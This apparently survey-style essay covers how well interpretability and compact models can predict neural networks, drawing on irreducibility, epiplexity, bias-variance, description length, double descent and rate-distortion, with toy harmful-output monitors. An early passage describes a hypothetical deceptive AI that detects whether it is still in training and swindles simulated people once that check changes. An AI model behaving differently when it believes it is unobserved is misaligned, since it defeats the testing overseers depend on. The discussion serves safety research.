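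Running a system is also a limited way to predict it. One run shows what the system does in one situation, and nobody can test every situation it will meet once a company deploys it. If the system is dangerous, running it may cause the harm that the interpreter hoped to prevent.

### Jenner's reply

Erik Jenner, another AI safety researcher, agreed that nobody will predict an advanced AI's actions in detail without running it, particularly if it is more intelligent than the person predicting them. But Jenner argued that interpretability can still be useful, because the system's internals may contain facts that take little computation to find and that answer important coarse-grained questions, such as whether it will kill everyone.

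Jenner gave a hypothetical example in which interpreters find a part of a network that seems to check whether the system is still in a training environment. The result of this check influences many other computations. When the interpreters alter the result, the system starts trying to swindle the simulated people it deals with. They have then learned something decisive about the system, although they could not have predicted any of its sentences. They still have to run it, but they can choose which run to try because of what they know about its internals.

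Jenner admitted that the example was unrealistically optimistic, but saw nothing in Park's argument that ruled it out. Jenner thought any equally concrete story about catching a deceptive AI would be too optimistic, and considered this one of the more plausible ones. Experiments alone face a harder problem, because developers can only test whether an AI would betray them given the chance by giving it that chance or fooling it into believing it has one.

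Nobody can predict the moves of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, without running it, but anyone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. Jenner imagined a chess program made of one large network that has learned by itself to search through possible moves. If interpreters discovered this search and found that the network gives high values to winning positions, they could guess before its first game that it plays well. Such predictions can be right even when the moves are unknown, because the program chooses moves that lead to winning positions. If the opponent plays differently, the program changes its moves but still wins.

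Rule 30 also has properties that are easy to predict. From a single 1, the outermost cells are always 1s and the pattern grows by one cell on each side in every row, so row n is 2n + 1 cells wide. This formula immediately gives the width of the billionth row, but finding that row's centre cell apparently takes an enormous calculation. Irreducibility therefore depends on the question as well as the system. Park's conclusion follows only if the questions that safety researchers care about are more like finding the centre cell than finding the width. Jenner made a similar point, asking Park to apply the argument to specific uses of interpretability and comparing it to impossibility theorems that sometimes don't matter in practice.

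Park accepted that coarse-grained facts about an AI might be useful but thought interpreters would have to be very lucky to find them quickly. Another critic observed that people are also hard to predict in detail, yet anyone who knows a person's goals and habits can make many useful predictions about them. Park agreed, but replied that identifying those goals from brain data alone is difficult. By then they were disagreeing about how hard it is to find the useful facts, and little about that follows from irreducibility. The hardness results for circuits are more relevant, although they too concern the worst case. A third participant objected that an agent could have deadly effects on the world without any recognisable intention inside it, which is relevant to whether coarse answers are enough for safety.

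### Epiplexity

A predictor who lacks the resources to run a system has to rely on regularities in its behaviour, and these may take more space to write down than the system's own rules. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) describes this as a general tradeoff in which producing an output with less work can require a much longer description. For example, Natal and Al-saadi's table replaces an eight-entry rule with one of 2^55 entries to skip 27 rows at a time.

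The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, and a short program could in principle play perfectly by examining every possible continuation, but no computer could finish the calculation. AlphaZero plays extremely well with a feasible amount of computation, but its network has tens of millions of parameters. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ask where the information in this network came from, since AlphaZero learned only from the rules and a simple training procedure. Kolmogorov complexity can't account for it, because the rules and the procedure together form a short program that produces the network.

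Their answer is a measure of information for an observer with limited computation. Take a source of data X and a limit T on the number of computing steps. Consider every program P that runs within the limit and gives a probability to each possible set of data. Let P* be the program that minimises

|P| + E[log2 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is the average number of bits needed to record the data with its help. The total then splits into two parts:

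- Epiplexity: S_T(X) = |P*|
- Time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = E[log2 1/P*(X)]

Epiplexity is the amount of structure the observer can use, and time-bounded entropy is the amount of information that still looks random to the observer. Coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. A string of alternating 0s and 1s has very little of either.

The difference from Kolmogorov complexity is clearest for a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short secret number into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. Cryptographers believe such generators exist. The string's Kolmogorov complexity is low because the generator and the secret number describe it completely. Finzi and colleagues prove that nearly every bit of the string counts as random to a fast observer without the secret number, and that the epiplexity for this observer is close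 to constant.

In one experiment, they trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on three cellular automata. Each network saw a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. The networks had between 1 and 9 layers, and the test data came to 100 million tokens, with results as follows:

| Rule | Behaviour | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
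| 15 | periodic | low | low |
| 30 | chaotic | as high as possible | almost none |
| 54 | moving particles that interact | medium | high |

The networks mastered rule 15 quickly, made no progress on rule 30, and kept improving on rule 54 with more computation. Each rule fits in eight bits and takes the same work to run for 48 steps, so neither the length of a system's rules nor the computation needed to run it determines how much a limited observer can learn about it. At 48 steps, rule 30 fits the claim that an observer must run the system or guess, but rule 54 doesn't, because the networks found regularities that improved their predictions.

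### Models longer than the program that made the data

A limited observer may need a model longer than the program that generated the data. To test this, Finzi and colleagues used a generator that draws 32 random bits, runs rule 30 on them for four steps, and then hides the first h bits of the starting row. A network sees the rest of the starting row and predicts the final row one cell at a time. If nothing is hidden, the network only has to apply the rule, but if five bits are hidden, it has to work out which of the 2^5 = 32 possible starting rows fit the cells revealed so far.

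In tests with three-layer networks, the prediction loss fell to h bits, the theoretical minimum, for every h from 0 to 5, but the computation needed to reach it grew exponentially with h. The estimated epiplexity also grew, because the networks had to learn to infer the missing bits, which the generator never does. Similarly, a mystery writer can choose the culprit first and then invent the clues, while a reader has to reason backwards from the clues to predict the name.

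In an easier version, the generator wrote a sequence of 512 symbols, using a table of probabilities for which of eight symbols comes next, and hid part of the table. The networks learned to use the visible entries and to estimate the hidden ones from the sequence so far. Epiplexity was highest when the networks needed both skills, although the generator used only the table. Finzi and colleagues think there is probably no fixed limit on how much longer an observer's best model can be than the generator, but they have not proved this.

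They estimate epiplexity from how networks train, so their results show how much structure transformers absorb. Some shorter program might predict equally well. Their two estimation methods typically give values that differ by a factor of several, but mostly agree on which data have more epiplexity. An observer with unlimited computation would not need the longer model, because a short program could try every possible starting row. The two-state source was different because its observer needed all of its infinitely many causal states to predict perfectly, however fast their computer was.

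More computation usually increased epiplexity, but Finzi and colleagues report an exception. They trained networks to predict rule 54 over 64 steps. Some networks predicted the last row directly from the first. With more computation, these networks predicted better and their epiplexity rose, probably because they were learning to recognise more kinds of moving particle and what happens when they collide. Other networks wrote out every fourth row, 16 in all. With little computation, they did worse than the direct networks. Above a threshold, they suddenly did better and the epiplexity of the best model fell sharply, probably because they had learned the rule itself and were running it. Writing out only 2, 4 or 8 rows gave no advantage.

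Finzi and colleagues expect such cases to be uncommon. A short program that simulated the laws of physics might in principle reproduce all the text and images people have ever made, but nobody could run it, so these data are full of structure for any real observer. An interpreter of a language model has the opposite problem, because they can run the network but the only known rule for doing so is its billions of weights. The interpreter can therefore get an answer for any one input without gaining a shorter model of the system.

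## What too little and too much detail cost

Suppose an interpreter runs a network on a thousand inputs and records what it does. To predict what the network will do next, the interpreter has to decide which differences among those records to build into a model and which to ignore. If the model has too little detail, it leaves out regularities that would have improved its predictions. A model with too much detail overfits, which means it includes chance events, such as three refusals in a row, and predicts that they will recur.

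### Bias, variance and noise

Statisticians split the expected error of a prediction into three parts. Let the quantity to predict be y = f + ε, where f is its true average and ε is chance variation with mean zero and variance σ². The interpreter fits a model to a sample, and the model predicts g. Another sample would have given another g, so let m be the average of g over all the samples the interpreter might have drawn. The error of one prediction is then

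y − g = ε + (f − m) + (m − g)

Now square both sides and average over samples and over ε. The products of different terms disappear, because ε averages to zero whatever the sample was, m − g averages to zero by the definition of m, and f − m is a fixed number. This leaves

E[(y − g)²] = σ² + (f − m)² + E[(g − m)²]

The noise, σ², is the same for every model. The squared bias, (f − m)², is large when the model is too simple to express the truth. The variance, E[(g − m)²], is large when the prediction depends heavily on which sample the interpreter drew.

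For example, suppose a language model refuses 40% of requests on ten topics and 60% on ten others. An interpreter who doesn't know this tries a few requests on each topic. The interpreter could build a coarse model, which estimates one refusal rate for all topics, or a fine model, which estimates a separate rate for each. The coarse model's rate averages 0.5, which is 0.1 away from the truth on every topic, so its squared bias is 0.01. The variance of either model is 0.24 (0.4 × 0.6) divided by the number of requests used to estimate each rate.

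| Requests per topic | Model | Squared bias | Variance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | one rate | 0.0100 | 0.0024 | 0.0124 |
| 5 | twenty rates | 0 | 0.0480 | 0.0480 |
| 50 | one rate | 0.0100 | 0.0002 | 0.0102 |
| 50 | twenty rates | 0 | 0.0048 | 0.0048 |

Noise adds 0.24 to every row. With five requests per topic, the coarse model predicts better even though it is wrong about all twenty topics. The fine model starts to predict better at about 23 requests per topic. The network is the same throughout, so the right amount of detail depends on how much data the interpreter has as well as on the system.

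### Simple rules and scarce data

Psychologists have found the same effect in rules of thumb. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) discusses three ways to judge which of two things scores higher, such as which of two cities has more people. All three use yes-or-no cues, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league. Multiple regression fits a weight to every cue. Tallying counts the cues in favour of each city without weighting them. Take-the-best checks the cues in order of how often each has been right, and bases its decision on the first one that differs between the two cities.

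Across 20 data sets from psychology, biology, sociology and economics, regression fitted the known cases best but predicted new ones worst. Take-the-best predicted new cases best, although it looked up an average of only 2.4 cues, compared with 7.7 for the other two methods. Experienced decision theorists had guessed that take-the-best would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

Gigerenzer and Brighton claim that ignoring information can sometimes improve accuracy, even when gathering and processing it would take no effort. This goes further than the usual defence of simple rules, which is that they save effort but lose some accuracy. Early work found that tallying does well when there are ten cases or fewer per cue, the cues overlap, and the best weights explain at most half of the variation. According to *Cognitive success*, take-the-best similarly tends to do better than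 weighting when samples are small and cues largely repeat one another, and worse when they don't, though there are exceptions.

Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, dispute the claim that heuristics work because they ignore information. In Bayesian inference, a prior is what someone assumes before seeing the data. They prove that Bayesian inference becomes tallying when the prior is infinitely strong and specifies only which way each cue points, and that weakening the prior gradually turns tallying into a version of regression. On the same 20 data sets, some model between the two extremes predicted best at every sample size.

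The refusal example works the same way. With five requests per topic, the interpreter can blend the two models, giving 18% of the weight to the topic's own rate and 82% to the common rate. This reduces the error above noise to 0.0106, lower than for either model alone. With 50 requests per topic, the best weight for the topic's own rate rises to 69%.

Parpart and colleagues conclude that discarding information is never optimal, but they set aside limits on computation, and their conclusion holds only if the prior suits the world. An interpreter who can keep only a few facts in mind may still do best with a rule that ignores the rest. There is less disagreement that simple rules can do better when data are scarce. In Parpart and colleagues' reanalysis of a data set on house prices, the simple rule take-the-best beat regression with 20 training cases and lost to it with 100.

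An interpreter can often get more data by running the neural network again, but this helps much less with rare behaviour. If a network has misbehaved six times in a million conversations, the interpreter has only six cases to learn from, and an explanation with two conditions is probably more reliable for predicting the seventh than one with twenty.

### Minimum description length

The split into bias and variance explains why detail can hurt, but an interpreter can't calculate either without knowing the truth. Minimum description length, a principle due to Jorma Rissanen, needs only the data. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives its simplest form, which is to choose the model H that minimises

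L(H) + L(D | H)

L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down the model. L(D | H) is the number needed to write down the data with the model's help, which is −log2 of the probability the model assigns to the data. Including a real regularity in the model adds fewer bits to L(H) than it removes from L(D | H), while including an accidental pattern usually adds more than it removes.

To apply the principle, we need to know how many bits each parameter takes. An interpreter who estimates a probability from n observations is uncertain about it by roughly 1/√n, so there is no point in writing it more precisely. That leaves about √n possible values, and specifying one takes log2 √n bits, or half of log2 n. For 1,000 observations, that is about 5 bits.

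Take 1,000 symbols from the stream with no two zeros in a row. A model that remembers the last k symbols needs a probability for each of the 2^k possible pasts. The costs in bits are as follows, with totals calculated before rounding:

| Symbols remembered | Parameters | Bits for the model | Bits for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 918 | 923 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 667 | 677 |
| 5 | 32 | 159 | 667 | 826 |
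| 8 | 256 | 1,276 | 667 | 1,942 |

Storing the raw symbols takes 1,000 bits. The model with no memory saves just 77 bits, because it can only use the fact that 1s are twice as common as 0s. The model that remembers one symbol captures everything predictable in the sequence. Models with longer memories predict no better and have more parameters to encode, and the one that remembers eight symbols takes nearly twice as many bits as storing the raw symbols.

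The table ignores the small gain from fitting noise. A model with spare parameters can shorten the description of the data by matching accidents of the sample, saving about 0.7 bits for each probability it estimates for a truly random outcome. The model that remembers five symbols saves about 6 bits this way and the one that remembers eight saves about 25, far fewer than the bits needed to describe their extra parameters. But if the interpreter leaves out L(H), the length of the model's own description, and chooses by fit alone, these savings will always lead it to choose the longer memory. Grünwald points out that it will then end up with a model that remembers the entire sample and gives it a probability of 1.

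The penalty of half a logarithm per parameter is approximate. Grünwald warns that it holds only when there are far fewer parameters than data and no estimated probability is close to 0 or 1. Here, 256 parameters for 1,000 symbols strain the first condition, and the second fails because a 1 always follows a 0. Most of the pasts in the larger models never occur, because they contain two zeros in a row. Only 13 of the 32 five-symbol pasts are possible, and 55 of the 256 eight-symbol ones. Counting parameters only for the possible pasts lowers the totals to about 731 bits for the five-symbol model and 941 for the eight-symbol model. The model that remembers one symbol still has by far the lowest total, but the one that remembers eight is now slightly better than raw storage.

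The best model can also grow as data come in. The two-state source described earlier needs infinitely many causal states for perfect prediction. An interpreter might start with a model that records only whether the last symbol was a 0. Adding a third state, which separates a single 1 from a longer run of 1s, saves about 0.009 bits per symbol, so after about 520 symbols the total saving exceeds the bits needed to encode the extra parameter. A fourth state reaches that point after about 3,700 symbols and a fifth after about 18,000. With 1,000 symbols, the three-state model therefore has the minimum description length.

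Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Pattern Discovery and Computational Mechanics*, say the minimum description length principle helped inspire their field, but stress that statistical complexity is not a description length because it measures only working memory, while minimum description length counts the rules themselves. Anyone who has to infer the rules from data must account for both. This includes the builder of a feature dictionary, which can be too coarse or too fine like any other model.

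### Energy wasted on useless memory

Information with no predictive value also has a physical cost. Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, consider any device whose state responds to a changing signal while in contact with surroundings at temperature T. The device might be a protein in a cell or a memory chip. Its state holds some information about the present value of the signal, I_mem, and some about the next value, I_pred. They prove that when the signal changes, the energy wasted on average is

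W = k_B T (I_mem − I_pred)

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. The formula measures information in nats, and a bit is ln 2, or 0.693, nats. At room temperature k_B T is about 4 × 10^-21 joules, so each useless bit wastes about 3 × 10^-21 joules. Over a longer run, the sum of these amounts is a minimum, because the device can lose further energy as it settles after each change.

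If the signal is a series of fair coin tosses, nothing a device stores helps it predict the next toss. If the signal is the stream with no two zeros in a row, a device that stores the latest symbol holds 0.918 bits, only 0.252 of which help predict the next symbol. It wastes at least 2 × 10^-21 joules per symbol on the other 0.667 bits. Yet the device stores nothing beyond the causal state, so it could waste less only by predicting less well. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that the smallest best predictor always needs at least as many bits as the past and future share, and here it needs more than three times as many.

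These amounts are far below what present hardware uses. If a device stored all 28 billion bits of the small network's weights and none of them had any predictive value, it would waste at least about 8 × 10^-11 joules each time the signal changed. No engineering can remove this minimum, but it is too small to matter for electricity costs. Still and colleagues also assume that the device doesn't influence the signal, so their formula doesn't cover an interpreter who interferes with a network to see what happens.

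### Engines that overfit

A device that predicts well can extract energy from a signal, and one that predicts badly can lose it. Boyd, Crutchfield and colleagues (2024), in *Thermodynamic Overfitting and Generalization*, study an imaginary engine that reads a tape of 0s and 1s and runs on whatever pattern it finds there. If the engine gave the next symbol a probability p, it gains

k_B T ln(2p)

A symbol correctly predicted with certainty yields about 3 × 10^-21 joules, and one given even odds yields nothing. If the symbol that occurs was given a probability of 1%, the energy lost is more than five times the energy gained from a certain one, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

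Boyd and colleagues generated 100 symbols from a source with five causal states. They trained engines with one, two or three memory states on the first symbol, then on the first two, and so on up to all 100. Training meant choosing the engine that would have extracted the most energy from the symbols so far. To find it, they tried every way of connecting the memory states and set each symbol's probability in a given state to the fraction of times it had appeared in that state. They then calculated how much energy the chosen engine would extract from an endless supply of new symbols.

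Engines with more memory always did at least as well in training as those with less. When trained on fewer than about 20 symbols, they often reached the maximum yield by finding a pattern that produced the string with certainty. But on new symbols, the three-state engines had an infinite expected loss until the training string was about 50 symbols long, because one of the two symbols had never occurred in one of their memory states and so was given a probability of zero there. After about 100 symbols, the three-state engine came close to the best any engine could do with this source.

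To prevent the losses, Boyd and colleagues added two penalties to training. The first is for preparing each probability in the engine, and it grows as the probability approaches zero. With this penalty, the best probabilities come from adding one to every count, so a memory state with counts of five 1s and no 0s gives a 0 a probability of 1/7 instead of zero. The second penalty is for starting the engine in a random memory state, which uses energy if the states make very different predictions. Training therefore keeps such differences only if the data strongly support them.

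The penalties were tested on 200 strings of 50 symbols each, using three-state engines. Engines without penalties had the highest yield in training but the lowest on new symbols, while the reverse was true of engines with both penalties. For strings of 4 to 128 symbols, only the engines with both penalties seemed to benefit consistently from extra memory. Too much detail could still lower the yield, since three-state engines extracted less energy on average than two-state ones on two sources that need only two memory states.

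Boyd and colleagues suggest that physical penalties of this kind may lead good predictors to arise in nature. Their results are good evidence that a penalty on detail helps these small engines, but weaker evidence that physics supplies the right penalty, because the researchers themselves proposed the penalty for preparing probabilities and set its strength.

### Very large networks and double descent

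Having more parameters than data does not always lead to overfitting, and many such neural networks work well on new inputs. When researchers train larger and larger networks on the same data, the error on new data often falls, rises to a peak and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. The peak comes at about the size where a network can first fit every training example exactly.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that double descent is neither new nor peculiar to neural networks, and reproduces it with simple linear models. A linear model with exactly as many parameters as data points generally has only one setting of those parameters that fits all the data, including the noise. With more parameters, many settings fit perfectly, so something other than fit determines which one training finds. Wilson thinks training tends to find simple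 settings because they make up a larger share of the possible settings in a larger network.

A preference for simplicity can replace a limit on size. In one of Wilson's demonstrations, a 15th-order polynomial with a penalty that rises with each power of x predicted at least as well as both a 2nd-order polynomial and an unpenalised 15th-order one. This held for small and large samples, and for simple and complicated curves.

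An older theorem makes the point without counting parameters. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ error on training data + √( (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

where n is the number of training examples and K is the Kolmogorov complexity of the trained network, given its architecture. If a classifier trained on 50,000 images can be compressed to 8,000 bits, the theorem guarantees with 95% probability that its error rate on new images is at most 24 percentage points above its rate on the training images. The guarantee is the same whether the network has a thousand parameters or a billion. Wilson reports that larger networks often compress to a smaller size after training than smaller ones do. On this account, double descent is a reason to distrust parameter count and is consistent with minimum description length.

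*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much a network has learned, and does so without compressing its weights. The method assumes a sender and a receiver who have the same untrained network and the same images. The sender transmits the labels in blocks, encoding each block with the network as trained on the blocks before it. This takes more bits than encoding all the labels with the finished network, and the difference measures what the network learned along the way. For a single probability estimated from n symbols, the difference is about half of log2 n bits, as in the worked example. On two standard sets of images, Yang and colleagues found a correlation of more than 0.9 between this measure and how much worse the networks did on new images than on training images.

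The peak may come from relying on a single fitted network. In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) trained image classifiers of different widths after replacing a fifth of the training labels with random ones. Individual networks showed the usual peak, but there was no pronounced peak after averaging the predictions of networks from eight randomised training runs, which sampled many settings compatible with the data.

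They then made all the labels random, so the best possible prediction gave each of the ten classes a probability of 1/10, for a loss of 2.303 nats. Near the peak, individual networks had an average loss of 8.659 because they were confident and wrong. The averaged predictions had the best possible loss, 2.303. Cheng and Spiegel treat this as support for their explanation rather than proof, since their theory gives only an upper limit on the error and their averaging is approximate.

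Nobody has a full explanation for realistic networks. *Compressive Sensing* (2026) describes the theory so far as partial results for simplified models. Fitting noise can also do harm. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) distinguishes benign overfitting, where the network still predicts almost perfectly, from tempered overfitting, where its predictions get clearly worse. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) adds that double descent appears when researchers measure complexity by parameter count, and that it should not be expected under ordinary training that stops early.

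Double descent mostly changes what counts as too much detail for an interpreter. If the interpreter's model is itself a neural network, having many parameters doesn't prove that it has overfitted, because it may still have learned something simple. The test for overfitting is how well it predicts new behaviour of the system.

A person gains less from this, because a model that predicts well can still be far too long to read. The averaged predictions in Cheng and Spiegel's experiment are even harder to read than a single network, because they combine many. But their result suggests that when several explanations fit the records about equally well, an interpreter who keeps considering all of them will probably make fewer confident mistakes than one who adopts whichever fits best.

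Extra capacity also helps only if the learning method favors simple models. Boyd and colleagues point out that an engine with unlimited memory and no penalty for complexity would store its training string and assign every other string zero probability, so its predictions would never recover as the engine grew. An interpreter who adds a new exception for every surprising record has the same problem, however many exceptions they can store.

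## The case that a coarse model can stay cheap as the system grows

Many doctors prescribe the treatment that works for most people instead of tailoring it to each patient's full history, because the extra thought takes effort and often changes little. *Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making* (Liu, Gershman and Bari, 2025) uses this example to introduce a formal version of bounded rationality, in which a decision-maker weighs the benefit of using more information against the effort it takes. An interpreter can weigh each detail in a model the same way, even with enough data to support all of them.

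### Paying for each bit

Let s be the state of the world, a an action, and U(s, a) the value of taking that action in that state. A policy is a list of probabilities p(a | s), one set for each state. The best policy is the one that maximises

E[U(s, a)] − λ I(S; A)

Here I(S; A) is the mutual information between states and actions, which is the average number of bits an action reveals about the state, and λ is the price of a bit. Someone who does the same thing in every state uses no information and pays nothing. The solution is

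p(a | s) ∝ p(a) × 2^(U(s, a)/λ)

where ∝ means "in proportion to" and p(a) is how often the decision-maker takes action a overall. If bits are cheap, the action depends mostly on the state, and if they are expensive it depends mostly on habit.

Suppose a monitor can either release or block a language model's outputs, half of which are harmful. It earns one point for a correct decision and none for a wrong one, and loses λ points for each bit of information it uses. Being right with probability q takes 1 − h(q) bits, where h(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. To maximize its expected score, the monitor should be right with probability 2^(1/λ) / (2^(1/λ) + 1).

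| Price of a bit | Share of decisions right | Bits used | Value after paying | Value if always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 67% | 0.08 | 0.585 | 0 |
| 0.5 points | 80% | 0.28 | 0.661 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 points | 94% | 0.68 | 0.772 | 0.75 |

If a monitor loses one point for each bit of information it uses, the best monitor is wrong a third of the time. Perfect accuracy would leave it with a score of zero, while guessing, which uses no information, would score 0.5.

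The result changes if only one output in a hundred is harmful. Releasing everything is then right 99% of the time, and the best monitor uses no information unless the penalty for using it is below about 0.15 points per bit. But if missing a harmful output is 99 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, some information is worth using however large the penalty is.

Economists call this approach rational inattention, a term from Christopher Sims's work. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) derives a similar trade-off from physics. It models the decision-maker as a machine that changes its physical state when it computes, and value minus processing cost corresponds to free energy. If this cost is zero, the decision-maker maximises expected value as usual. The cost measures how far the final choice departs from a prior, which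 is what the decision-maker would have done without thinking. *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) explains that a prior that treats all actions alike gives the logit rule, a standard formula in which an action's probability depends only on its value. Psychologists use the broader term resource-rational analysis for explaining behaviour as the best use of limited mental resources, whether or not those are measured in bits.

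Liu and colleagues tested whether people act as if using more bits of information carried a mental penalty. In the first of four experiments, 97 people saw one of four images and pressed one of four keys. Each image had a best key, which was rewarded 75% of the time, compared with 25% for the others. Always pressing the best key takes two bits. The experiment varied the pause between images because slow decisions lose more reward when the pause is short. Across the experiments, people earned close to the maximum for the number of bits they used, but they used fewer bits than would have earned the most, even allowing for the time decisions take. In all four, the best-fitting mental penalty rose faster than in proportion to the bits.

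The researchers fitted these models of effort after the fact, and the experiments tested only memorised pairs of images and keys. If the finding carries over to explanations, a model with twice as many bits is more than twice as hard for a person to use. Assuming that each bit takes the same effort would then understate the case for coarse models.

### Two regimes

The least information that keeps the average penalty for errors within a limit D is the rate-distortion function,

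R(D) = min I(X; X̂), over all codebooks whose average penalty is at most D

X is the true state, X̂ is the observer's estimate of it, and a codebook gives the probability of each X̂ for each X. R(D) is the minimum average number of bits the estimate must carry about the state to keep the average loss at or below D. If a monitor judges equally many harmful and harmless outputs and loses one point per mistake, R(D) is 1 − h(D) for D up to 1/2, where h is the binary entropy function.

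Marzen and DeDeo (2017), in *The evolution of lossy compression*, study how this minimum changes as an organism's environment gains more states. An animal can put tigers and lions in one category because it loses little by confusing them, whereas it may die if it mistakes a tiger for a bush. The model environment has N equally likely states, and recognising a state correctly has no penalty. Marzen and DeDeo draw the penalty for each possible confusion at random from either an exponential distribution or a lognormal one, which occasionally produces very large penalties. They also vary the smallest possible penalty, d_min, and search by computer for the best codebook.

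If the organism can tolerate an average penalty above d_min, the information it needs levels off as N grows. Marzen and DeDeo call this the low-fidelity regime. Suppose the penalties average 1, can be arbitrarily close to 0 and follow the exponential distribution, and the organism tolerates an average of 0.01. About 1% of confusions then have a penalty below 0.01. In an environment of 1,000 states, each state has about 10 harmless substitutes. Naming one state in 1,000 takes 10 bits, and not caring which of the 10 it is saves 3.3 of them. With a million states, naming one takes 20 bits, but each has 10,000 harmless substitutes, which saves 13.3. In general, the requirement is at most

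log2 (1 / P(d < D))

where P(d < D) is the share of confusions with a penalty below D. That is about 6.6 bits here, however large N becomes, and the best codebooks need fewer. The largest penalties make no difference, because the organism never has to risk those confusions as long as it has harmless ones to choose from.

If the organism wants an average penalty below d_min, no confusion is harmless enough to make freely. For large N, the information it needs in this high-fidelity regime lies roughly between two limits that both grow with the number of states:

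(1 − D/d_min) log2 N ≤ R(D) ≤ (1 − D/d̄) log2 N

where d̄ is the average penalty for a confusion. The next table compares the low-fidelity example with a high-fidelity one, in which every penalty is one point higher and the organism tolerates an average of 0.5. It includes small corrections that the simplified limits leave out.

| States | Low fidelity, bits needed | High fidelity, bits needed |
|---|---|---|
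| 1 thousand | at most 6.6 | 4.0 to 6.7 |
| 1 million | at most 6.6 | 9.0 to 14.1 |
| 1 trillion | at most 6.6 | 18.9 to 29.1 |

Marzen and DeDeo measure the environment's complexity by log N, the number of bits needed to name a state, so they describe the resources needed for high fidelity as growing linearly with complexity. In their 2015 preprint of the paper, they measure complexity by N itself and describe the same growth as logarithmic.

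To stay in the high-fidelity regime, organisms have to process information ever more efficiently as their environment gains states. Marzen and DeDeo expect that many can't keep up and end up near the threshold, barely able to make the least important distinctions. This may help explain mimicry. If predators don't tell toxic species apart, a harmless species is safe once it resembles a toxic one about as closely as toxic species resemble each other. An interpreter risks the opposite mistake, taking a harmful behaviour for one of the many harmless ones it no longer tells apart.

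### Whether the low-fidelity regime applies to neural networks

The number of bits an observer needs levels off only if the number of harmless substitutes for each state grows as fast as the number of states. Marzen and DeDeo show that this can still happen when penalties are partly correlated, but they also give a case where the number of bits keeps growing. If the state is a number that follows a bell curve and the penalty is the squared error, each doubling of the curve's spread adds one bit, provided the observer tracks the state at all.

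The random yes-or-no tables discussed earlier are another such case, because an explanation has to grow with the table even if it is allowed to be wrong on a quarter of the entries. About 2% of all possible 20-entry tables differ from a given one in a quarter of the entries or fewer, but only 0.1% of 40-entry tables do. These harmless substitutes become rarer as the table grows, so the interpreter can't simplify as much by ignoring the differences between them.

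A neural network could grow in either way. If a larger language model has a thousand new ways to phrase a refusal, and the interpreter cares only whether it refuses, the new phrasings are interchangeable and the interpreter needs no more detail than before. But if the model has learned a thousand unrelated facts and the interpreter wants to get most of them right, the detail needed grows with the number of facts. The low-fidelity result therefore mainly helps interpreters with a few fixed questions.

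The result also leaves out the codebook, the list of which states can substitute for which. R(D) counts the bits that pass through the organism's senses at each observation, but not the memory needed to store this list. When penalties are random, the list has no pattern that could shorten it. Marzen and DeDeo compare their organism to someone using a search engine, who needs no more keywords as the web grows because any of the many new pages on a topic will do. But the search engine has to index all those pages. Marzen and DeDeo acknowledge that they ignore the resources needed to process the information. Statistical complexity likewise leaves out the memory needed to store a model's rules.

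In a related study, *Weak universality in sensory tradeoffs* (Marzen and DeDeo, 2016), the state probabilities are random as well as the penalties. In simulated environments with up to 500 states, R(D) varied less between environments as the number of states grew. In large environments it seems to depend only on coarse statistics, namely the distribution of the penalties and how evenly the states occur. The evidence is mostly from simulations, with mathematical arguments only for very low and very high distortion. The best codebooks, however, differed greatly between environments. Marzen and DeDeo suggest this is why many animals can fix the number of their sensory neurons early in development and leave the wiring to experience. An interpreter might similarly be able to predict how many bits a summary will need, but still have to study each new system to find out what to put in it.

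### AI in a vat

A model can also stay small because its user can observe only part of the system. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) consider a developer who wants to test an AI agent in a simulated world before releasing it. The agent interacts with the world only through its inputs and outputs, so the simulation just needs to give the right probabilities for what the agent observes after each sequence of actions. If two simulations agree on all of these probabilities, no agent can tell them apart, however intelligent it is.

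In the paper's example, a robot handles a deck of 13 cards. At each step it either moves the top card to the bottom or shuffles the deck, and it sees only the colour of the card on top. The deck has 13! possible orders, or about 6.2 billion. But the robot can't distinguish two orders with the same pattern of colours, so the simulation can treat them as one state. If six cards are red and seven are black, only 1,716 patterns remain, and the simulation needs 11 bits of memory instead of 33. For a full pack of 52 cards, it needs 49 bits instead of 226. The memory still grows with the deck, by nearly one bit per card, because the order of the colours affects what the robot sees.

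Rosas and colleagues also model what the robot knows, which they reduce to the number of red and black cards it has seen since the last shuffle, or roughly 13² states. These counts are enough only until every card has come up once. After that the cards return in the same order, so the robot can predict the next colour with certainty if it remembers the sequence, but not from the counts alone.

Merging states that behave identically doesn't always give the smallest model. Suppose an agent sets two lights on or off, and can then check only one of them before both reset. An ordinary simulation needs four states to remember the settings. But "both on" can be represented by weights of 1, 1 and −1 on "only left on", "only right on" and "both off", so the simulation needs only those three states. With these weights, the chance of seeing the left light on is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the chance for the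 right light is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. The weights add up to 1 and every prediction is correct, but they can't be the probabilities of being in each state, because one of them is negative.

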